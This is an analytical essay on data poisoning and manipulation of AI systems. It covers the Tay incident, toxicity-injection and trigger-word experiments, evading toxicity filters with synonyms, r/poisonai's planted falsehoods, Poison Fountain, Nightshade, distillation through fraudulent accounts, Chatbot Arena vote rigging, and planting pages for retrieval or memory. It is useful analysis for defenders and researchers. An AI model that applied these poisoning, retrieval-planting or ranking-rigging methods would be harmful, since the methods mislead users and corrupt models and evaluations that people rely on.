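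Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users of the forum 4chan, among others, sent it racist and sexist messages, and within hours Tay was posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't describe in detail.

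Users wrote many of Tay's worst tweets themselves. They told the chatbot to "repeat after me", and it published their words under Microsoft's name. Tay didn't need to learn anything to produce these tweets, though people usually describe the incident as a chatbot learning racism from Twitter.

Tay also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay might have picked this up from other users that day, from earlier messages in the same conversation, or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published anything that would show which.

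In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) treat Tay as a case in which abusive users changed what a chatbot learned, though they acknowledge that the incident yielded little technical information. It is safer to treat it as evidence about pranksters. They turned up within hours because Tay replied publicly within seconds, which gave each success an audience that a thumbs up in ChatGPT doesn't have.

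### Google bombing

Google bombing shows that volunteers can also carry out pranks that take longer. Google ranks a page partly by the words in the links that lead to it. In late 2003 bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website, and it became the top result for that phrase. They had little competition, because hardly anyone had another reason to put those words in a link. Bush's supporters retaliated by linking the same words to the film-maker Michael Moore and to Jimmy Carter. In January 2007, after tolerating the jokes for more than three years, Google changed its ranking software to stop them.

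The prank took little persistence. Each blogger spent about a minute adding a link, the link stayed up, and anyone could run the search and see that the joke worked. In January 2009 the White House redirected Bush's old web address to Barack Obama's page, and Obama briefly became a top result for "failure", though most of the people who had made the links had presumably stopped thinking about them years before.

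### Teaching a chatbot to be abusive

Weeks and colleagues tested whether users could poison a model's weights, as many people believe they did to Tay. They took two small chatbots, one with 140 million weights that they had trained themselves and a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with about 400 million. They retrained each on 60,000 replies from simulated conversations in which other chatbots played the users, some of them abusive.

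The models learned to imitate users' messages, because a chatbot that trains on its own replies reinforces its mistakes. The attacker therefore wrote the sentences the model would learn to produce. The table gives the share of replies that were abusive when the attacker used whichever of three ways of writing the abuse worked best.

| Conversations poisoned | Smaller model, polite message | Smaller model, abusive message | BlenderBot, polite message | BlenderBot, abusive message |
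|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% | 38% | 3% | 32% |
| 30% | 22% | 61% | 8% | 43% |

If attackers poisoned 1% of the conversations, a polite user would hardly notice a difference. The attackers had to poison 30% of the conversations, sending only abusive messages in them, to make the smaller model abusive to polite people about a fifth of the time. BlenderBot was less affected, perhaps because Facebook had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

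A trigger word worked much better. With 10% of conversations poisoned, it produced an abusive reply about 75% of the time in the smaller model and 71% in BlenderBot. But BlenderBot reached 71% only when the planted abuse was repetitive, and repetitive abuse is easier for a developer to find. When the abuse was more varied, BlenderBot's rate was 6%.

Weeks and colleagues filtered out messages that a classifier marked as toxic, and this cut the smaller model's rate of abusive replies to abusive messages from 61% to 6%. The rate rose back to 37% when the attackers swapped some words for synonyms to fool the classifier.

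These experiments make it plausible that a crowd could have corrupted a chatbot that learned this way. They are weaker evidence about today's assistants, because reinforcement learning rewards text the model wrote itself, so swearing at ChatGPT doesn't directly teach it to swear. The shares are also very large for a popular service. If a company trains on 100 million conversations, 1% is a million.

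### The rabies joke

The best-known prank on AI in 2026 came from the Reddit group r/poisonai. Members post absurd claims, for example that blue whales are orange, and reply as though the claims were true. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the group had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after it began.

A favourite claim was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting President Trump and infecting him. In June a website that looked like a local West Virginia broadcaster's ran the story as news. The search engine DuckDuckGo then showed people the false answer that Trump had died on 7 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited the fake news page and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" its software, and corrected the answer.

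The citations suggest that DuckDuckGo's model retrieved the story, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it, which suggests a change in its weights. DuckDuckGo also uses other companies' models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4 (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*). If the story had been in those models' weights, DuckDuckGo couldn't have removed it.

The joke may not have needed a crowd either. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words in one retrieved comment could sway the answers to a cluster of related questions. The fake ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists that Schneier quotes took one person 20 minutes to write. The group's 46,000 followers may have mattered mainly because they made the joke fun to join.

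Their posts could still enter training data, since developers value Reddit for its ordinary human conversation. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts are clearly satire. But because the satire is obvious, a developer can easily exclude it by leaving out everything posted under the group's well-known name. A claim that the president is dead would also have to compete with a huge amount of honest text that mentions him as alive.

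### Poison Fountain

Protesters want change more than amusement. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages for crawlers to follow. The links lead to code that looks sound but contains logic errors. Futurism quotes the project as saying that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

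According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people directly involved in developing AI conceived the project. The insider said its members work for large American AI companies, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. Their Reddit community aims to feed crawlers one terabyte a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, nearly as much text as Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model.

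Serving a terabyte of this code doesn't mean that a model has learned from all of it. Nobody appears to have published how much of the code crawlers have collected, how much gets through developers' filters, or whether any model writes worse programs as a result.

Poison Fountain will probably have little effect on the leading models. In the Souly experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a model because no other text contradicted them, whereas faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the training data. Developers also train coding models by having them write programs, running the programs and rewarding the ones that work, which directly discourages the errors Poison Fountain supplies. A small developer who skips most of these steps is more vulnerable.

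Supporters disagree about the purpose of the Poison Fountain project. In a Hacker News discussion of the same name, one commenter took it as a way to make developers pay for clean data by poisoning the data of those who scrape instead. Another disagreed, replying that the project's website simply presents AI as a threat. A third hoped that worse models would allow more time for other action.

The disagreement changes what counts as success. If a crawler starts avoiding a poisoned website, an owner who wanted to keep their writing out of AI has succeeded, but one who wanted to damage the model has failed.

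### Nightshade

Nightshade, a tool for artists from the University of Chicago, is meant to deter scraping. It changes images in ways people barely notice, but an image generator trained on them learns false associations, such as that a dog looks like a cat. Its developers said they wanted to make unlicensed images more expensive to train on than licensed ones, not to break models. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a popular generator, responded to a chosen prompt, and the damage spread to related subjects.

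People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, but nobody seems to have shown that it damaged a commercial image generator. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, which identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy in tests and could remove much of the alteration. A developer could probably use such a tool to train on the images anyway, but it would add expense, which is part of what Nightshade's makers wanted.

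*AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE* (SugarRhi~, October 2026) still recommends the tool in a list of ways to protect creative work. The list had 207 likes after three days. It also includes AdNauseam and TrackMeNot, which confuse advertisers and search engines and have little to do with training AI. The popularity of "poisoning" tools is therefore a poor measure of how much poison reaches a model.

### Who bears the damage?

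If Poison Fountain worked, programmers who asked an assistant for help would get faulty code, and the people who use their programs would be affected too. The company could restore an older checkpoint. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government offices often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. It gives no example of a protest that harmed such a system, but the reasoning is sound, and it is a problem for the protesters because their poison is most likely to work on systems they weren't thinking about.

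Poison can also affect a model's answers on subjects the attacker didn't intend to target. The essay *I'm worried about adversarial training data* describes a small test on GPT-2, an early language model. The author added 100 copies of an advertisement for an invented hacking app to about 50,000 training examples. The model then recommended the app to somebody who wanted a flight to New York. A larger model would probably confuse the subjects less, and a developer would normally remove 100 identical copies. But a protester still has no way to limit the effect to people who deserve it.

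Protesters can answer that companies took their work without asking, and that people shouldn't rely on a model built this way. One can accept this complaint and still think poisoning hurts the wrong people. In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) sympathises with opposition to the exploitation of creative work but finds it hard to count poisoning as resistance to it. Nightshade is easier to defend, since an artist alters only their own pictures, and a company can avoid the harm by not using them.

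### How long do volunteers keep going?

The crowd around Tay lasted less than a day, until Microsoft switched Tay off. The group r/poisonai has lasted much longer, but nearly all of its growth came early. It had roughly 45,000 members in late June 2026, when the rabies story was in the news, and AdNews found only about a thousand more in mid-August. The rabies story was the group's greatest success, yet it seems to have attracted few new members, though people may have kept posting as much as before.

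Hosting costs can also stop a volunteer. pengfold (2026) runs a website that feeds endless nonsense to AI crawlers, and the site was receiving 300,000 to 500,000 requests an hour. In March the hosting company warned that the site was on course to send out two terabytes that month, which would incur extra charges. Pengfold began to block the networks that sent the most crawlers. Poison Fountain's target of a terabyte a day is about 15 times that traffic. Another activist, julianoliver, spreads some of the expense of a similar "Poison-as-a-Service" project by asking the public to donate unused web addresses as entrances to it.

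Volunteer efforts last when most participants have almost nothing to do after the first few minutes. A blogger's link, an altered picture or a hidden link to Poison Fountain stays in place without further work. Corrupting preference feedback would take continual work, because honest users keep supplying new ratings and the volunteers would have to match them at every update. That work is dull, and nobody can see the result. Volunteers are therefore much more likely to poison the public web for years than to keep up a campaign of false ratings, even though the web is the slower way into a model.

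### Do AI agents replace the crowd?

One person can now produce as much text as a crowd. The abusive users in the Weeks experiments were all software, and one version consisted of a freely available model and eight prompts. Feeding text to web crawlers doesn't take a crowd either. IETF's *Feeding the Crawlers*, a set of slides from an internet standards meeting, describes a website that generates pages as bots request them. The site has tens of billions of possible addresses and has answered more than 600 million requests.

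Agents help an attacker less when the attack needs many accounts. A few thousand 4chan users bring a few thousand real accounts, with different histories and internet connections. One person with a thousand agents has to buy or create the accounts, as a spammer would, and hope the developer doesn't notice that they belong together. Weeks and colleagues left this problem out of their experiments.

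Automation would also take away what members of r/poisonai enjoy, which is inventing nonsense and presenting it seriously to strangers. A protester who wants the damage itself loses nothing by automating, so the most durable volunteer campaign is likely to involve a few committed people and a lot of software. Even Poison Fountain, which requires little from website owners once they have added a link, depends on somebody to keep the poisoned pages online and pay for them.

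## Would rival AI developers sabotage each other's models?

AI developers have money and technical staff that volunteers lack, and they have a good idea of how their competitors train models because they train their own in much the same way. This makes them some of the most capable potential poisoners, but they can usually gain more by improving their own models than by damaging a competitor's.

### What a worse rival is worth

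If a developer made a competitor's coding assistant worse, some of the competitor's customers might switch. The competitor might also lose part of its technical lead while it looked for the problem, and its reputation could suffer for longer. Sabotage pays if

$$s\,L > F + e\,P$$

where $L$ is the profit the victim loses to other companies, $s$ is the share of it that goes to the saboteur, $F$ is the cost of the campaign, $e$ is the chance of exposure and $P$ is what exposure would cost.

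Suppose the victim loses $100 million and four rivals divide it equally. The saboteur gets $25 million, and the other three together get $75 million. If the saboteur has a 5% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss is $50 million, twice its gain, even if the attack itself costs nothing. These numbers are invented, but exposure would probably bring lawsuits and make the saboteur's own customers wonder whether they could trust it. Several employees would have to keep the secret, in an industry where people often leave to join a competitor.

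$L$ may also be small, because the developer is likely to notice any fault bad enough to drive customers away. OpenAI caught and reversed ChatGPT's flattery within days. A subtler fault, such as slightly worse code in one programming language, might last longer, but few customers would leave over it.

A company that mainly wants to hurt a competitor's reputation can test the competitor's model and publish the model's real failures. This is legal and works the same day.

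### Copying through thousands of accounts

Several companies have allegedly run networks of accounts large enough to poison a rival's model, but used them for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, accuses Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude.

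Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies got access through proxy services, which resell Claude to people who can't buy it directly. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

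Later reports gave larger numbers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June letter to US senators that attributed 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to Alibaba between April and June. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

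| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Fraudulent accounts, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May–July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
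| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given |

A seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

Alibaba's software made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request, and Alibaba trained its Qwen models on the results. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

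These counts all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, gives the general charge some official support. It names five of the same companies, plus StepFun, and says they also copied GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory is weaker support for Anthropic's exact totals, because the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data.

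The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a SenseTime research institute. He called distillation common practice and described the accusation as an attempt to hold China back.

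In July, US officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude to build its Kimi K3 model. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* reports that China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. According to Deutsche Welle, the ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports the ministry's view that the American accusations have no basis in fact or law.

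### Why copiers make unlikely saboteurs

A company that copies Claude wants Claude to keep giving good answers, because its own model learns from them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Poisoning Claude would have spoiled MiniMax's own training data. Anthropic's reports are therefore good evidence that a developer can run thousands of accounts against a competitor, but no evidence that any developer wants to make a competitor's model worse.

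The same accounts would also be hard to use for poisoning. A copier gets what it wants as soon as Claude answers, so an account can be worth buying even if Anthropic bans it the next day. A poisoner's accounts have to go unnoticed until the next training run, because a developer that finds them can throw out their data. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some of DeepSeek's to individual researchers. Many of the accounts used Anthropic's API, the paid service that lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' data by default, so even 151 million exchanges might have had no effect on Claude's weights.

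There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer sabotaging a competitor's model through user data. Anthropic has examined these networks closely and was willing to name the companies behind them, so it might well have reported sabotage if it had found any, although that would have meant telling customers that somebody had tampered with Claude.

### Could the copied company poison the copier?

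A company whose model is being copied can poison a competitor much more easily than someone rating ChatGPT's answers can, because its model writes the answers that the competitor collects. If Anthropic recognised the accounts Alibaba uses to collect Claude's answers, it could give them subtly wrong ones, and Alibaba might train those errors into Qwen.

The copiers seem to be aware of the risk. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that copiers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect "defensive countermeasures". Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. The measures it has since described hide information. For example, Claude summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. Anthropic's public reports don't mention giving copiers false answers.

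False answers would be risky because an account that looks like a copier's might belong to an honest customer. Any errors in the answers Moonshot passed on would also have reached its own customers. But the risk of exposure would deter a developer less than in ordinary sabotage, since a company that complained about poisoned answers would have to explain how it got them.

The major developers' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing one. These terms are meant to prevent copying, but they could also help a victim of sabotage. A competitor has little legitimate reason to run hundreds of accounts, so a developer that found such a network could probably sue for breach of contract without proving that the accounts had changed its model, which would be very difficult.

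### Rigging the rankings

Developers have a clearer motive to cheat in public rankings, because a company that raises its own score keeps the benefit. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, shows a visitor answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_i-Q_j)/k}}$$

Here $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ are the two models' scores, and $k$ sets the scale. The site picks the scores that best fit all the votes.

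Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, but models have recognisable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and four universities trained simple software to identify a model from the words in its answers. With well-chosen questions, the software was right more than 95% of the time for most of the models tested. The researchers then added fake votes to a simulated copy of the ranking.

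| Change in rank | Fake votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Third down to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |

The attacker has to ask far more questions than it votes on, because the site picks models at random and rarely picks the target.

Pushing the top model down one place took about as many votes as lifting the second model to first. But a developer can recognise its own model more easily than a rival's, because it can log the model's answers or add a hidden watermark, and it gains more from raising its own model. If the company in fifth place pushes the leader down to second, the company that was second benefits most.

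*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred fake votes could raise a model's rank. With 20,000 fake votes, models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's matchups. The main tests used weaker models well down the list, so they are less informative about the contest for first place.

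With no defences in place, the largest cost in the Google-led study was $440 to build the identification software. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, limits on how often people could vote and a rule that discarded votes when an answer named its model. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. But *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* describes an October 2024 experiment in which researchers sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got past its bot checks.

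The site could also ignore repeated questions. The attacker would then have to prepare new questions, at about $2.20 each. The 45,000 questions needed to move from second to first would cost about $99,000, plus the price of the accounts. That would deter a hobbyist, but a large AI company might consider it cheap for first place.

Another defence is to publish a slightly altered ranking. A cheater who copies the published order to look like an ordinary voter will then copy its errors, which makes the account easier to spot. However, honest readers get a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discarded unlikely votes, and their best cheating methods still moved a model up at least six places.

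Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. Rigging the ranking wouldn't change any model's weights, but for most developers it would be a better use of fake accounts than sabotaging a rival's model, because the developer who rigs it gets the whole benefit and can see the result on a public page.

### When a government backs the company

A government that wanted its country's AI industry to catch up would have more reason to sabotage a foreign model than any one company would. If three of the four rivals in the earlier example were Chinese, the Chinese government could count their combined gains of $75 million, rather than one company's $25 million. It might also value delaying American AI even if no Chinese company gained customers, just as it might pay for propaganda that earns no money.

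The usual deterrents are weaker across borders too. An American company would struggle to enforce its terms of service in China, and Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The American agencies think the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered it.

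Sabotage would still carry a political risk. The US has threatened sanctions over distillation, and China has promised to retaliate if those sanctions harm its interests. China's Commerce Ministry can defend distillation as something everybody does, but it couldn't defend poisoning a competitor's model that way.

The American government could attempt something similar with less effort, because it would need only one cooperative developer to put errors into the answers that Chinese companies collect. There is no public evidence that it has tried. China would need to keep thousands of accounts active until the next training run, and a successful attack would damage models whose answers its own developers use for training. China will have less reason for restraint if its developers stop relying on American models, either because their own become good enough or because the Americans find a way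 to keep them out.

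## When would changing the weights pay better than easier routes?

Sellers, governments and thieves have mostly left models' weights alone because easier methods work. Poisoning makes sense for them only if it achieves more than the same money and effort would elsewhere. A seller who wants to reach a chatbot's users can already publish web pages for it to retrieve, try to plant notes in the assistant's memory, or pay for an advertisement next to the answer.

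### Four ways to reach a chatbot's users

| | Weights | Retrieval | Assistant memory | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours in Cursor's loop, probably months for a general chatbot | An hour to about a week | As soon as the assistant saves the note | Once the ad passes review |
| Reach | Potentially every user | Users whose questions bring up the page | One user per note | Users on plans that carry ads |
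| Precision | Low, because the effect can spread to other subjects | High for an invented name, low for a crowded subject | High, because it reaches people who clicked the company's button | High, because the advertiser picks topics and places |
| Durability | Until later training overwrites it | Often weeks | Until someone deletes the note | While the advertiser pays |
| Proof of effect | A change after a release, with many possible causes | The answer cites the page | Almost none that the company can see | Clicks and sales |
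| Risk of exposure | The developer may link the accounts | Anyone can read the pages | The link contains the instruction | None, because the ad carries a label |

Planting notes in an assistant's memory is a poor choice for most sellers. Each note reaches only one person, and the 31 companies that Microsoft found trying this with "Summarize with AI" buttons couldn't check whether an assistant had saved theirs. For most sellers, the main alternatives to changing the weights are therefore influencing what the model retrieves and buying advertising.

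### How often does a planted web page work?

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested retrieval on ten AI search tools: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants. In April 2026 they wrote about a concept and a product they had made up, and an opinion on an already widely covered subject. They posted an article on each topic to nine websites that accept public posts. Every article contained distinctive phrases so that the researchers could recognise their text in an answer.

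| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages overstate how well the method worked because they exclude tools that never cited an article and, for the other tools, the days before the first citation. Across all the answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted phrase. ChatGPT cited the concept but never the product or the opinion.

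The product's poor result may have been bad luck. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods, and posted three articles on each. Nine of the ten got into at least one tool's answers, and 29% of all answers repeated a planted phrase. So it seems fairly easy to influence retrieval when nobody else has written about the subject. A mattress company competing with hundreds of honest reviews faces a situation more like that of the opinion topic.

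The choice of website made a big difference. In all five matched pairs, an article on a site the tools often cited appeared before a similar article on a site they rarely cited. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get noticed, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them. A single purchase is weak evidence of how often such services work, but it shows how little an attempt can cost.

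*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that a single planted page was often enough to influence a model's answers. The researchers published one page on each of 56 obscure topics, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro used or linked to the page in 31% of their answers. The rate was 42% for pages on sites that search engines could find more easily. Only 27% of the planted content that the models used or cited came with a warning. But the researchers asked only about the planted terms, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would suggest a planted supplement to a parent who asks about supplements in general. A supplement seller who uses this method still has to get parents to ask about the product by name.

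### Few of the retrieved pages get cited

An assistant retrieves far more pages than it cites. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports a consultant's analysis of 27 conversations in which ChatGPT cited 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved. This figure is often used to warn marketers, but it is not a general rate.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent shopping and business questions to the small model GPT-5.4 nano and found that it consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3, or about 12%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the ChatGPT website's own searches. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and cited 6.5, while GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved 74 and cited 7.8. The cited counts include supporting pages that users may not see, so they can't be used to calculate an exact citation rate. The share of pages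 cited seems to depend heavily on how many the model reads, since the number cited changes much less.

A page's position in the model's search results matters more to a seller than the average citation rate. In Chen and Koudas's tests, the model cited 44% of the pages at the top of its results and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Outsiders usually can't see that ranking. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 5 of the 604 addresses ChatGPT cited appeared in the search results its consumer interface exposed. An agency that assumed ChatGPT chose its sources from those visible results would calculate a meaningless citation rate.

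A page's lead in ChatGPT citations can also fade. When Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website, citations in two-week periods shared 40% of their variation if the periods were two weeks apart, but 14% if they were ten weeks apart. Deleting a page doesn't always end its influence, however. Four days after Liu and colleagues took down their articles about an invented concept, Doubao was still citing it.

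### What an advertisement costs

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by the end of August the ads were running in more than 40 countries and earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In early September OpenAI listed 52 countries where businesses could buy ads without going through a salesperson. OpenAI dropped a $50,000 minimum for American businesses in May (Quartz, 2026), so small companies can afford to try the ads.

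Ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers. A mattress company can therefore pay to appear under a recommendation but can't buy the recommendation. Its ads also don't reach many paying ChatGPT users, because only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

In mid-2026 the default price for ChatGPT ads was $60 per thousand showings, according to PPC Land. At the 0.68% click-through rate it cites, that is almost $9 per click. Advertisers could instead pay by the click, and OpenAI suggested bidding $3 to $5. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) found that advertisers were paying $3 to $22.

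Most shops would struggle to make money at those prices. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze based on online shops' sales data. In US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 of revenue, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a ChatGPT click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the same return as on Google. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click.

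Some advertisers do better than the average. OpenAI mentions a shop whose revenue from ads was three times what it spent on them, although OpenAI is promoting its own product and will naturally choose a good example. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026) reports that most advertisers in the data saw no sales from these visits.

An advertiser can see when an ad does badly and stop paying for it. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* page says there are no benchmarks yet for good performance, but advertisers can count their own clicks and sales. Someone who has poisoned a model may not find out whether the attack worked.

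### The expected gain from the weights

The spam condition compared the profit from one more message with its cost. An attack on the weights needs more terms:

$$G = s\,(Q\,u\,d\,p\,m\,T) - C - B$$

- $G$ is the expected gain, and $s$ is the chance that the attack works.
- $Q$ is the number of relevant questions people ask each month.
- $u$ is the share of those questions that the model answers without retrieval.
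- $d$ is the rise in the share of those answers that recommend the product.
- $p$ is the share of the extra recommendations that end in a sale, and $m$ is the profit on a sale.
- $T$ is the number of months the effect lasts.
- $C$ is the cost of the attack.
- $B$ is what the next best route would earn with the same money.

Take an invented pillow company that makes $30 on each sale. People ask a chatbot 200,000 relevant questions a month, and it answers half of them without retrieval. The attack raises the company's recommendation rate by five percentage points, and 2% of the extra recommendations lead to a sale. If the attack works, it earns

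$$200{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \times \$30 = \$3{,}000 \text{ a month}$$

Over three months that comes to $9,000, but with a 20% chance of success the attack is worth only $1,800. With everything else the same, the attack is worth $24,000 to a mattress company that makes $400 per sale.

There are no good public figures for the cost of such an attack, so the costs here are also assumptions. In the earlier illustration, the developer accepted 20 ratings from each account and used one in a hundred, so getting 200 examples into the training data took 20,000 ratings from 1,000 accounts.

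| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 at $1 each | $1,000 |
| Ratings | 20,000 at one minute each, paid at $5 an hour | $1,667 |
| Planning and checking | 40 hours at $50 an hour | $2,000 |
| Total | | About $4,700 |

On average, the pillow company would lose about $2,900, while the mattress company would gain about $19,300 before subtracting what the next best route would earn. The mattress company would still lose its $4,700 four times out of five. The estimate also excludes the cost of getting caught. If exposure would cost the mattress company $1 million, a 2% chance of exposure would add $20,000 to its expected costs, which is more than the expected gain.

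### Are those inputs realistic?

The 2% conversion rate is probably too high. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* counted 44,437 purchases in 4.1 million visits from ordinary ChatGPT links between February and August 2025, a rate of about 1.1%. That rate includes only people who clicked through to a shop. Many people who read a recommendation never click, though some of them may buy the product later in a way the shop can't trace to ChatGPT.

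The share of questions answered without retrieval is even less certain. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental-health questions, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for 50.3% of requests and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 88.2%. In Chen and Koudas's data, GPT-5.4 nano cited nothing in 31% of its answers about American home internet and 65% of those about specialised business software. But these are small models, which researchers tested through developer interfaces. When Liu and colleagues used the search features of consumer products, ChatGPT cited web pages in 98% of its answers. If only 2% of questions were answered without retrieval, the mattress company's $24,000 would shrink to $960.

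The formula may also be incomplete, because the weights influence answers that use retrieval too. Chen and Koudas first asked GPT-5.4 nano, with search switched off, which brands it would recommend for each question. When it later searched the web, it put a brand into its search queries 67% of the time if it had already named the brand for that question, and 11% of the time otherwise. In 46% of cases where an answer named a brand the user hadn't mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand. A company that got its name into the model's weights might therefore benefit whether or not the model searches.

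Chen and Koudas present this as a hypothesis, since well-known brands also have more customers and more coverage. Even if the hypothesis is right and the attack works equally well on every question, the pillow company's expected $1,800 would only double to $3,600, which is still less than the attack costs.

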